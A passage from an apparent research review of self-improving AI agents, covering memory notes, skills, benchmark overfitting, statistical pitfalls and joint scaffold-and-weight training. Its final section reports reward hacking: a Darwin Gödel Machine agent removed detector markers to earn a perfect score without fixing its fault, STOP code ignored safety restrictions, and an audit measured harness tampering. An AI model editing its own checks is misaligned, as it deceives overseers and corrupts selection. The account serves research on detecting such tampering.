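Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts to write its lessons. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's WebArena score from 48.8% to 51.8%.

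### Telling good lessons from bad ones

ReasoningBank's judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping tasks. To test how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping some correct verdicts at random. The agent did best with a perfect judge, but its success rate changed little between 70% and 90% accuracy. A misjudged run can still lead to sensible advice, and the agent is instructed to consider whether each retrieved item is worth using.

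Random errors are probably easier to tolerate than the errors of a real judge, which may repeat the same mistake. If the judge accepted every payment fix that ran without an error message, the shop's agent could collect several wrong notes that supported one another.

Feedback quality had a large effect in the experiments in *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). ACE builds a long list of short notes and puts it in the agent's prompt. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when it had the correct answers while learning. Without them, the score still reached 57.2%, because running the code showed the agent many of its mistakes.

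Labelling terms in financial reports gives no such signal. When ACE learned as it went along and saw the correct label after each attempt, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7%. Without the labels, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, so the notes made it worse. But on a set of financial calculations, notes written without the correct answers still raised accuracy by 11 points.

ACE can also tolerate an occasional bad lesson. In another version of the labelling test, ACE learned from a training set with correct labels and reached 78.3%. Zhang and colleagues then had a model insert harmful lessons. Accuracy fell only to 76.1% when the model inserted one every five steps, but it fell to 66.7%, below the score with no notes, when the model inserted one at every step.

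### Finding the right note again

A memory with thousands of items won't fit in a prompt, so the scaffold has to choose among them. ReasoningBank uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It compares the embedding $q$ of the new task with the embedding $m$ of each earlier task:

$$\text{similarity}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}.$$

The result is close to 1 for texts with very similar meanings. By default, ReasoningBank takes the single most similar task and puts all of that task's items in the prompt.

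This method can miss a useful note because it compares tasks, not notes. Suppose a customer reports that a refund was a hundred times too large. If this report has a similarity of 0.6 to the earlier discount bug and 0.8 to an old report that the refund button didn't respond, the agent would get the notes about the button instead of the one about cents.

Retrieving more experiences did not solve this. On the shopping tasks, success rose from 39.0% with no memory to 49.7% with one experience, then fell to 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra experiences brought in noise or conflicting advice. Skills have a similar problem. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work on large skill libraries in which agents may have failed because they picked the wrong skill, not just because the prompt was too long.

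### Context collapse and itemised updates

ReasoningBank never merges or deletes anything, so its store keeps growing. Another system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, has the model rewrite all its notes after each task. Zhang and colleagues ran it on AppWorld and found that a rewrite can destroy most of what the agent has learned. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words) and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it reached with no notes.

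Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse". In the shop, a rewrite might reduce 200 specific notes to "Handle payments carefully", losing the fact about cents. The AppWorld collapse shows that one bad summary can undo many steps of learning, but it is a single case, and Dynamic Cheatsheet still raised the average score across the benchmark from 42.4% to 51.9%.

ACE avoids full rewrites by storing each note as a separate item with its own identifier and two counters:

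1. The agent works on a task and marks which notes helped and which misled it.
2. The same model, in a role called the Reflector, reads the log and extracts lessons, refining them over as many as five rounds.
3. In another role, the Curator, the model writes only the new items.
4. Ordinary code adds these to the list and updates the counters. It also uses embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates.

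The note about cents might have six helpful marks and one harmful mark, which it got when the agent wrongly applied it to shipping fees, which the shop stores in dollars. The Curator can add a note about shipping fees without changing the others. If it later writes "Product prices are whole numbers of cents", the code can recognise this as a near-duplicate.

On AppWorld's standard tasks, the full ACE system raised the average score from 53.3% to 70.3%. When the model had to rewrite all the notes instead of updating individual items, the score reached only 56.9%, so most of the gain depended on keeping the items separate.

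### Memory files and skill folders in products

Anthropic gives developers a memory tool that leaves much of this work to the model. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, describes how the model can use it to create, read, update and delete files that remain available in later conversations. The shop's agent could open its notes at the start of a session and correct the line about cents, but only if it noticed that the line was wrong.

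Skills have a more standard form, which Anthropic published in October 2025. Each skill is a folder with an instruction file and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The agent can use a skill's name and one-line description to decide whether to open the rest, so unused skills take up little of the prompt. A skill for the shop might contain a checklist for payment bugs and a script that tests discounts and refunds.

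The same skill folder can work with different models and products. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands. It also counted about two million publicly available skills, compared with 37,000 in January 2026, though the count may include duplicates from different sources. Most skills consist of a single file of instructions. The average quality score was 6.2 out of 12.

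### Are self-written skills any good?

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software, and automatic tests check the results. Skills supplied by contributors and approved by reviewers raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and scaffold. In one task, the agent had to identify flood risks from river data. It succeeded 1.9% of the time without a skill and 68.5% of the time with one that named the standard statistical method and explained how to run it.

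The average gain probably overstates how much skills help with everyday work. Reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and the benchmark used only skills from the top quarter by quality.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote instructions for that type of work, but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. All three agents did worse than with no skills at all:

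| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Approved skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Judging by the logs, the advice itself was only part of the problem. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened or mentioned its skill. This explains why the skill didn't help, but not why scores fell below those without skills. In the Claude Code runs, writing the skill could use up the time for the task itself. One agent had already produced a correct 3D file while preparing its skill, but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent could produce the file again.

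Some skills did contain errors stated as fact. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In the next session, the agent ran the script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The approved skill had warned against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes this example less clear-cut.

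The clearest success was misleading. On a task about fixing a website's unstable layout, the self-written skill worked where the approved one failed. But the self-written skill listed the exact components at fault and every page element the test would check, so it contained the answers for that one website.

Other results suggest that models gain little from writing a skill just before they need it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that such skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points in an earlier version of SkillsBench, so the size of the harm seems to depend on the models and set-up. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test on investment tasks, agents had to write a skill, reload it and finish the task within 12 turns, and the skill usually did not improve the result.

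Neither benchmark tests what happens when an agent revises its skills over many tasks, a gap that *SkillFlow* (2026) notes in SkillsBench. ReasoningBank and ACE come closer because they write notes after the agent has tried a task and reuse them on later ones. Both improved results when the feedback was good. The difference between the self-written and approved skills may therefore depend more on testing and review than on whether a person or a model wrote them.

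### Notes that go stale or get in the way

Suppose a programmer changes the shop's payment code to store prices in dollars. An agent that still relies on the old note could charge customers a hundred times too much. ReasoningBank would keep the note indefinitely. ACE's counters would respond slowly, because a note that helped with 20 tasks before the change and has misled the agent on two since would still score 20 to 2.

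Zhang and colleagues suggest extending ACE to regularly remove outdated notes and check for contradictions. For notes about code, the scaffold could also record which file each note came from and prompt the agent to recheck the note whenever that file changes. Their experiments didn't measure how often notes go stale or how much harm this does, and a benchmark whose apps and documents stay the same can't measure either.

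Even correct notes can distract the agent. *GenericAgent* (2026) summarises research showing that models have more trouble finding information in the middle of a long prompt than near the beginning or end, and that irrelevant text competes for their attention. If the scaffold puts 200 notes around a short bug report, the agent may overlook a detail in the report.

Approved skills sometimes did harm in a similar way, lowering the pass rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, often because they recommended a complicated method when a simple one would have worked. Pass rates rose by an average of 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, but by only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Skills of ordinary length raised pass rates by 21.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the longest, although only five tasks had skills that long.

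Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed notes than with short summaries. Their results support keeping details, but not keeping everything. On financial labelling, ACE's accuracy was 78.6% when its notes were limited to 10,000 tokens and 78.3% when the limit was 100,000.

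## Whether the gains are real and how far they can go

Most self-improving systems try many versions and keep the one that scores highest. That score usually overstates how good the version is, because it partly reflects luck.

### The luckiest of 80 versions

Suppose an agent produces 80 versions of itself and none of the edits has any effect. Every version has a 50% chance of solving any task, and the system tests each version on 50 tasks. The average version solves 25, but the scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

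$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.071,$$

or about 7 points. The highest of 80 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The best version will therefore score about 50 + 2.4 × 7.1, or 67%, which looks like a gain of 17 points. Testing every version on 500 tasks would cost ten times as much and still leave a false gain of about 5 points.

This example treats every task as a coin toss, which exaggerates the problem. Real agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. If the agent always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves another 20, and depends on luck for the remaining ten, the best of 80 versions gains about 7 points.

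Held-out tasks correct the error because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to them. In the coin-toss example, the winner's expected score on new tasks is 50%. A single result can still be off by 7 points with only 50 new tasks, or by about 2 points with 500. The correction also works only if the held-out tasks aren't used to choose the winner. If researchers test ten finalists on the same 50 held-out tasks and report the best score, they again get a false gain of about 11 points.

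Luck can't explain a gain as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points. But many of the gains researchers reported in 2026 are between one and five points, small enough for luck to matter.

### Gains that stay on one benchmark

A scaffold can also fit a benchmark too closely. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several improvement methods on 120 tasks from a benchmark of legal work, using Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. They then tested the final scaffolds on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of professional work that the methods had not used.

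| Method | Legal tasks used in the search | Held-out legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| RRSI with its restrictions removed | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Meta-Harness gained the most on the tasks used in the search and less than one point on the other benchmarks. Two other methods scored below the starting scaffold on those benchmarks. Results on the held-out legal tasks didn't reveal this weak transfer, because every method gained about two points on them. Testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark can show that a scaffold won the search by luck, but not that it has adapted to the benchmark's style of question or grading.

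Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that named no task but closely followed the benchmark's grading scheme. Another method, TTHE, added about 1,000 words that apply only to marked-up copies of legal documents. Those words take up space in the prompt on every other kind of task.

RRSI, short for regularized recursive self-improvement, restricts the search in several ways:

- It limits how many edits a new version can combine, from three or four at first to one by the end, so that it becomes clear which edit helped.
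- A language model reads each edit before testing and rejects any that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark.
- It tests the unchanged scaffold repeatedly to measure how much the score varies by chance. A new version can't fall below the best score so far by more than this amount.
- It allows a version to use many more tokens only if the gain is larger than the chance variation.
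- It marks components that haven't recently helped for deletion.

On terminal tasks, each test had 178 attempts, and chance could change the number of successes by three. RRSI accepted an early edit that added seven successes, though it more than doubled token use. It rejected a similar edit that added three successes and used 26% more tokens. In the legal search, it tested 32 versions and kept only four edits.

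RRSI's largest gain, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, was 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark used in that search. The same scaffold gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. RRSI's largest gain on a benchmark not used in the search was 4.7 points on JobBench, a set of office tasks, and came from the legal search. When Xia and colleagues repeated the legal search from the beginning, the JobBench gain was 5.3 points, so the first result probably wasn't luck. The new scaffold used 55% more tokens per attempt than the starting one, and some of the improvement may come from that extra computing.

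Other results on transfer are mixed. *ModularRSI* (2026) reports gains on both terminal tasks and software bugs, regardless of which the search used. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues found that in four of nine tests the relative gain was larger on tasks whose logs the model hadn't read than on tasks whose logs it had, though the unread tasks also helped to select the edits. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured five levels of generalisation, each further from the search conditions, and found that the gains from existing methods were inconsistent across the levels.

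### Would more attempts have worked as well?

An improvement search runs the same tasks many times. A simpler way to use those runs is to leave the scaffold alone and let the agent retry each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a budget of five attempts per task. The table shows average success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any attempt passed its tests.

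| Use of the budget | Agent can't see the tests | Agent can use the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Improving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Improving a separate scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without the tests, scaffold improvement did slightly worse than making no changes. With them, the final scaffold solved 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the starting scaffold. Most of the apparent gain to 79.0% therefore came from having several attempts.

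This comparison leaves out one advantage of a better scaffold, which is that the search for it happens only once, while repeated attempts use extra compute on every future task. A scaffold that really helped would eventually use less compute overall. To check for a lasting benefit, Wang and colleagues revised the scaffold using 45 tasks, chose a version using ten more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. The test set is too small to rule out a gain of a few points, but a large gain should have shown up.

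Scaffold changes did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its play, and 77.5 when it could also change its memory, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for comparing screens and tracking places they had visited, and these tools raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game from 11.8 to a perfect 100. On a second set of games, which included NetHack and a theme park simulator, the average gain was about 11%.

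The games left more room for improvement, and their detailed feedback made it easier to tell whether a change had helped. A terminal agent needs little more than a way to run commands, so its remaining failures may be due to the model. Each game-playing agent adapted its scaffold to its own game, so these results don't show that the scaffold would help with a new one.

### Who writes the change and who uses it

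Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested whether models that are better at tasks also write better changes to agents, and found little sign that they do. Seven models wrote changes, mostly skills, for the same three agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points.

Skills written by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, raised an agent's SkillsBench score by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for skills written by Claude Opus 4.6. That difference is too small to rank the two models. In one data-processing task, the agent failed because it left out a filter for events that marked a finished job. Both models wrote a skill with essentially the same steps, and the agent succeeded with either one.

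The model that used the changes mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, the weak Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, the mid-range Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. The strongest model had the least room to improve. The weak model opened its skills only 25% of the time, versus about 96% for the strong models, and often stopped following them partway through a task. Lin and colleagues report each model's best result across three writers, which adds some selection noise, but not enough to explain a gap this large.

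These results are evidence against fast recursive improvement, because a more capable model would gain less from each change and would not write better changes. But the models writing the changes followed a fixed procedure, which may have hidden differences between them. In Xue and Yang's mathematics test, a stronger improver helped only slightly under a fixed pipeline but much more when it could decide how to work. A strong model may be a much better improver only when it also chooses what to test.

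### A rule for accepting a change

An edit can fix the failures that prompted it and break tasks that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a rule that allows for both, as well as for errors in measurement. It accepts an edit only if

$$\hat L \ge \tau, \qquad \hat D \le \delta, \qquad \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D) > 0.$$

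$\hat L$ is how much the edit raises the overall success rate by fixing tasks the current agent fails. $\hat D$ is the average change, up or down, on tasks the current agent already solves, and $\hat Z$ is the current agent's failure rate. The hats mark estimates from a test, and each $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely error in one of them. The designer sets the thresholds $\tau$ and $\delta$.

Suppose the online shop's bug-fixing agent fails 40% of its tasks. The designer requires fixes worth at least 10 points overall ($\tau = 0.10$) and allows an average change of 5 points on tasks that already work ($\delta = 0.05$). Without measurement error, even the worst permitted edit would gain 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05, or 7 points. If the error limits are 0.02 for $\hat L$, 0.03 for $\hat D$ and 0.02 for $\hat Z$, the guaranteed gain is

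$$0.10 - 0.02 - 0.62 \times 0.08 = 0.03.$$

Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains from successive edits to a self-improving system add up, with a small chance of error that the designer can set. Measurement error has reduced the guaranteed gain by more than half. The guarantee covers only the kind of tasks in the test and what the test's score measures.

The rule can also stop improvement too early. It treats every edit as doing the maximum damage the designer allows, so once the agent's success rate is high enough, no gain can offset the assumed loss. If the shop's agent reached a 96% success rate, the limit with $\delta = 0.05$ would be 1 − 0.96 × 0.05, or 95.2%, even with perfect measurements. The rule would then reject an edit that fixed half the remaining failures and broke nothing. A second rule avoids this by using the measured losses from each edit.

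In a test on data-science programming, an agent generated 288 edits, and the rule accepted only two. About 26% to 39% of the edits seemed to meet the target on extra tasks, depending on how the agent generated them. One rejected edit had an estimated $\hat L$ of 14.6 points, well above the required five, but its 48 validation tasks were enough to guarantee only 3.8 points. Further runs showed that the edit would have improved the overall success rate on the extra tasks by at least 5.6 points.

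### The cost of checking smaller gains

Confirming a small gain takes far more test runs than confirming a large one. Suppose two versions of a system each solve about half their tasks. At the usual 95% confidence level, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference requires about 390 runs of each version for a 10-point gain, 1,570 for five points and 9,800 for two. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce these numbers, but halving the gain still roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

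As an agent improves, its remaining possible gains get smaller and take more runs to confirm. Cai and colleagues prove that no method of checking can fully avoid this problem. In the hardest cases, an agent ten times closer to a perfect score needs at least ten times as many runs to confirm a further gain, even if the method chooses its tasks cleverly and stops as soon as it can. Faster models would shorten each run, but runs also take much longer when an agent takes on week-long tasks.

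### Why a fixed ceiling forces gains to shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin give an argument for diminishing returns in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. If an agent can't reach a score above some fixed ceiling, its future gains can't add up to more than the distance to that ceiling, so an endless series of gains must shrink towards zero.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the agent starts at 0.40 and the ceiling is 0.80. Its gains can total at most 0.40. If the first gain is 0.20 and each later gain is half the one before, the scores are 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.775, and never pass 0.80. A steady gain of 0.05 per round would reach the ceiling in eight rounds and then stop.

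Under this argument, gains can still grow for a while. Gains of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 add up to 0.21, which is within the limit, but a further gain of 0.24 would exceed it. Progress can therefore accelerate before it levels off, which could matter a great deal if the limit is high.

The conclusion also depends on how researchers measure quality. Any score that stops at 100% must level off, even if the agent's ability doesn't. The length of task an agent can complete, for example, has no obvious maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended goal might have no fixed ceiling.

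### How a new scaffold might widen what a frozen model can reach

Rewriting its scaffold could let an agent make improvements that it currently can't. Suppose the shop's agent avoids fixes that affect two parts of the payment code because it can't test one part without disturbing the other. If it writes and saves a script that runs each part separately, it can make and check those fixes without any change to its weights.

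In the numerical example, this could raise the ceiling from 0.80 to 0.90 when progress was stalling at 0.775, so the next gain could be 0.06 after one of 0.025. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the frozen model still sets a limit that no scaffold can pass, so the ceiling could rise several times but not forever. Neither assumption is proven, and a wider reach doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the gains may still shrink.

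Two studies found that changes shrank over successive rounds of revision, but they can't settle how far self-improvement can go. When agents revised their fixes for 55 software bugs, the average gain per round fell from 9.7 points to 3.3 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 15.6 to 2.9 with the stronger Claude Sonnet. Part of the fall came from the agents having already solved the easier bugs. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next, but it fell in a similar way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools. In both studies, the agents were revising other software, not their own scaffolds.

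The deciding experiment would keep the model and the tasks fixed and compare four scaffolds:

1. one with no tools
2. one that can run tests
3. one that can also search the code
4. one that can also write new tools and keep them

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues specified, but did not run, an experiment comparing four scaffolds. For each scaffold, researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share rises from one scaffold to the next, the added tools have expanded the range of tasks the model can solve. If it levels off with the first three scaffolds but keeps rising with the fourth, the agent is expanding that range itself as it works. If it stays the same with all four, these scaffolds don't expand the range.

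### Will progress speed up or level off?

The case for continuing acceleration depends on improvements that help produce further improvements. The improvers in *Hyperagents* wrote memory and score-tracking tools that helped with an unrelated job, as the improvement@k test showed. A new tool may also extend what a frozen model can do, as in the games. Over longer periods, the developer replaces the model itself. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. If AI systems speed up the development of the next model, any limit set by the current one may not last long.

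Sceptics can point to evidence that gains shrink after the first round. *The Trinity* (2026) describes an agent that improved its scaffold over four rounds with the same underlying model. Its average score on benchmarks it hadn't used to improve itself rose from 42.1 to 64.1. The first round added 15.6 of those 22 points, and the next three added 6.4 combined. Small gains are also harder to confirm, and the strongest models often gain least. Even a large share of AI-written code isn't a measure of how much faster research is going, because people may still do the slowest parts.

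For a single frozen model, the evidence favours the sceptics. Early rounds mostly fix obvious weaknesses, such as a missing editing tool or an overlong prompt, and an agent can fix each only once. The argument for acceleration is stronger when the model changes too, but experiments that change only the scaffold can't test this.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

Some systems try to get past the limits of a frozen model by training it. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 improves an agent that runs on the open model gpt-oss-120b. Claude reads the agent's logs and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train gpt-oss-120b. In all three reported tasks, Claude rewrote the scaffold until progress stalled, then trained the model by adjusting a small set of added weights.

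| Task | Starting scaffold | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speed of a program for graphics chips (higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The chip program became about 12 times faster after training, a gain unlikely to be noise. The legal result is less reliable because the system ran its training attempts on the test cases, so the final score doesn't fairly measure how it would perform on new ones. Training also used additional computing time, and a fair comparison would have used the same amount for more scaffold changes.

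The gene-activity result doesn't support Hebbar and colleagues' strong claim that training gave the model knowledge no scaffold could supply. The trained model's main discovery was to round its estimates to whole numbers of zero or more, which takes two lines of code. The search over scaffolds missed this step but could have found it. Hebbar and colleagues also warn that scaffold changes and training are both optimized against the same evaluator, so together they may exploit its weaknesses and produce an agent that fails elsewhere.

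SIA relies on a separate and more capable model to direct the changes. MASS, which Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, introduced, uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, for every role. A cycle goes as follows:

1. The model writes a workflow that divides a research task among several copies of itself. The workflow sets out what each copy does, in what order, and what it reports back.
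2. The copies carry out the task. The model compares the result with the best one so far, and then revises the workflow.
3. The model runs the best workflow 18 times on each task and picks out the best runs.
4. Training teaches the model to work as it did in those runs. The training examples leave out the workflow's instructions, so the model learns to organise the work without them.
5. The trained model takes over every role in the next cycle.

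Workflow changes produce better examples, and training on those examples builds the behaviour into the model. On three held-out research tasks, two outside judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the trained model's work to the original model's 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. They preferred the second-cycle model's work to the first-cycle model's 60.8% of the time. The second cycle's gain looks larger than the first's, as it would if improvement were accelerating, but two cycles and three tasks are too few to establish a trend.

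MASS also gives some evidence that the improver got better. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out both its own workflows and those written by the first-cycle model, and the first-cycle model's workflows won 64% of the time. The model's verdicts on finished work agreed with the outside judges' 73% of the time at the start and 93% after two cycles. Its training examples covered only the research tasks, not writing workflows or judging results.

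The gains on public benchmarks were smaller and didn't extend to every kind of work. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the score rose from about 29% to 32%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, though a difference that small may be due to chance.

*Evo²* (2026) trains an improver more directly. It records which scaffold edits helped and uses those results to train both the model that diagnoses failures and the model that proposes edits. The resulting scaffolds ranked first on coding benchmarks other than the one used to develop them.

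## When a system can edit the tests that judge it

A self-improving system may be able to change the code that runs the test, computes the result or saves it. This differs from luck or a scaffold that fits one benchmark too closely, which can inflate a score but leave the test itself working.

Raising a score in this way is a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. An ordinary coding agent that cheats on one task gets one false pass and starts the next task afresh, but a self-improving system can keep the cheat as part of its program.

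### How a false gain spreads

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a large change to its scaffold. Nearly all of the change is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

Suppose the online shop's bug-fixing agent makes this change when it can solve 50% of its test tasks. Its recorded score rises to 100%. If the system always edits its highest-scoring version, as SICA does, it will choose this one. The next version starts as a copy, so it inherits the two lines and also scores 100%.

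Once a system has changed its tests so that it always scores 100%, the score can't separate good edits from bad ones. If a later edit breaks the file-search tool and the agent solves only 30% of its tasks, the record still shows 100%. A version that left the tests alone and solved 70% would rank below it. The improver uses past scores to decide what needs fixing, so the false scores mislead it too.

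Wang and colleagues call such edits tampering. Their definition covers changes that raise the recorded score without improving the agent's ability, and changes that break a rule of the process, such as a limit on which files the agent may read.

### A perfect score for an unfixed fault

Zhang and colleagues describe a real case in an appendix to their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). It began with a fault in the frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, without calling the tool, when its input grew very long. In one log, the invented result showed six tests passing, although the model hadn't run any. This result then became part of the model's input. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a public summary of the work, the agent later took such results as evidence that its code was correct.

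The researchers then used the DGM to try to fix this. They tested each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks and gave it up to two points per task. An agent earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and could then earn a second if the model really used tools throughout.

To detect made-up tool calls, the scaffold added special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. A function hidden from the agents then searched the model's own text for these markers. If they appeared there, the model was imitating a tool call instead of making one. The agents had instructions not to change the markers.

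Two agents stood out in 150 rounds. Agent 96 averaged 1.67 points. Its ancestors had improved the logging to make invented calls easier to spot, then tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the model's text. This reduced the fault but didn't eliminate it. Agent 114 averaged a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent, but it still had the fault. The last change had removed the markers the detector relied on, so the detector found nothing.

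The cheating agent was the better of the two if judged only by score. The researchers noticed the problem because the DGM records every change and the agent it came from, so they could trace the perfect score to the edit. Sakana AI says this record made the case easy to detect, but that more work is needed to prevent such attempts.

The comments in the edited code describe the change as a move to a more structured log format. The code doesn't show whether the model was tidying the log or trying to satisfy the detector, but the edit broke an explicit instruction either way.

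STOP had already raised a similar concern, because Zelikman and colleagues found that it sometimes produced code that ignored its safety restrictions.

### An audit of five systems

Wang and colleagues wanted to find out how common tampering is. They sort each case by what the affected code does and by which obligation the edit breaks. The code can have one of five roles:

- **execution:** running a version of the agent
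- **evaluation:** turning its output into scores or judgments
- **selection:** choosing which versions to keep
- **recording:** saving versions, results and decisions
- **propagation:** passing versions, results or notes to later rounds

The table lists the seven obligations in simplified form, with hypothetical breaches by the shop's agent.

| Obligation | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| A score measures what it is supposed to measure | A score for fixing bugs counts closed reports instead |
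| Records match what happened | The saved score differs from the measured one |
| The code follows the required procedure | The agent approves a fix without the required test |
| The agent stays within its permissions | It opens customer files that the task doesn't allow it to read |
| Protected files stay intact | An edit changes a test that should stay fixed |
| Results carry the right source | The system files one version's score under another version |
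| Nothing required is missing | The average leaves out tasks that crashed |

The overwritten accuracy is therefore a breach in recording, because the saved number doesn't match what happened.

Nobody had reliable labels for tampering in real runs, so Wang and colleagues built a test for possible auditors. They took recorded changes from the DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write one to five pairs of edits for each change. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but one broke an obligation and the other was harmless. The auditor, usually a language model, saw the whole change and the earlier versions of the affected files, and had to identify the lines where the tampering occurred.

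GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the tampering, but it wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits and cost about 30 times as much. Wang and colleagues chose Luna to audit the published runs of four self-improving systems and ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but not its own scaffold.

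| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings still in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the average number of findings per run that entered anywhere in the best agent's lineage and were still present at the end. The published ADAS files don't contain enough information to reconstruct its lineages. In the DGM and Hyperagents, some findings from the first ten rounds remained through runs of 80 to 100 rounds. One would expect this if a search removes inherited flaws only when they lower the score or an edit happens to replace them.

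These figures don't show that tampering helped an agent win. At 1.18 findings per round, a DGM lineage of three changes would average about 3.5 findings even if tampering had no effect on selection.

### What counts as a finding

The audit's findings seem to contradict those of the DGM researchers, who reviewed their agents' changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. Much of the difference probably comes from the audit's broad definition. Wang and colleagues' categories do not depend on the model's intent or on whether the edit benefited the agent, so an ordinary bug that files a result under the wrong version can count, even if it lowers the agent's score. The 63.1% is therefore not the share of rounds in which the DGM cheated.

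Some findings must also be false alarms. Suppose a real change consists of ten harmless edits, and Luna has a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - (1-0.063)^{10} = 0.48.$$

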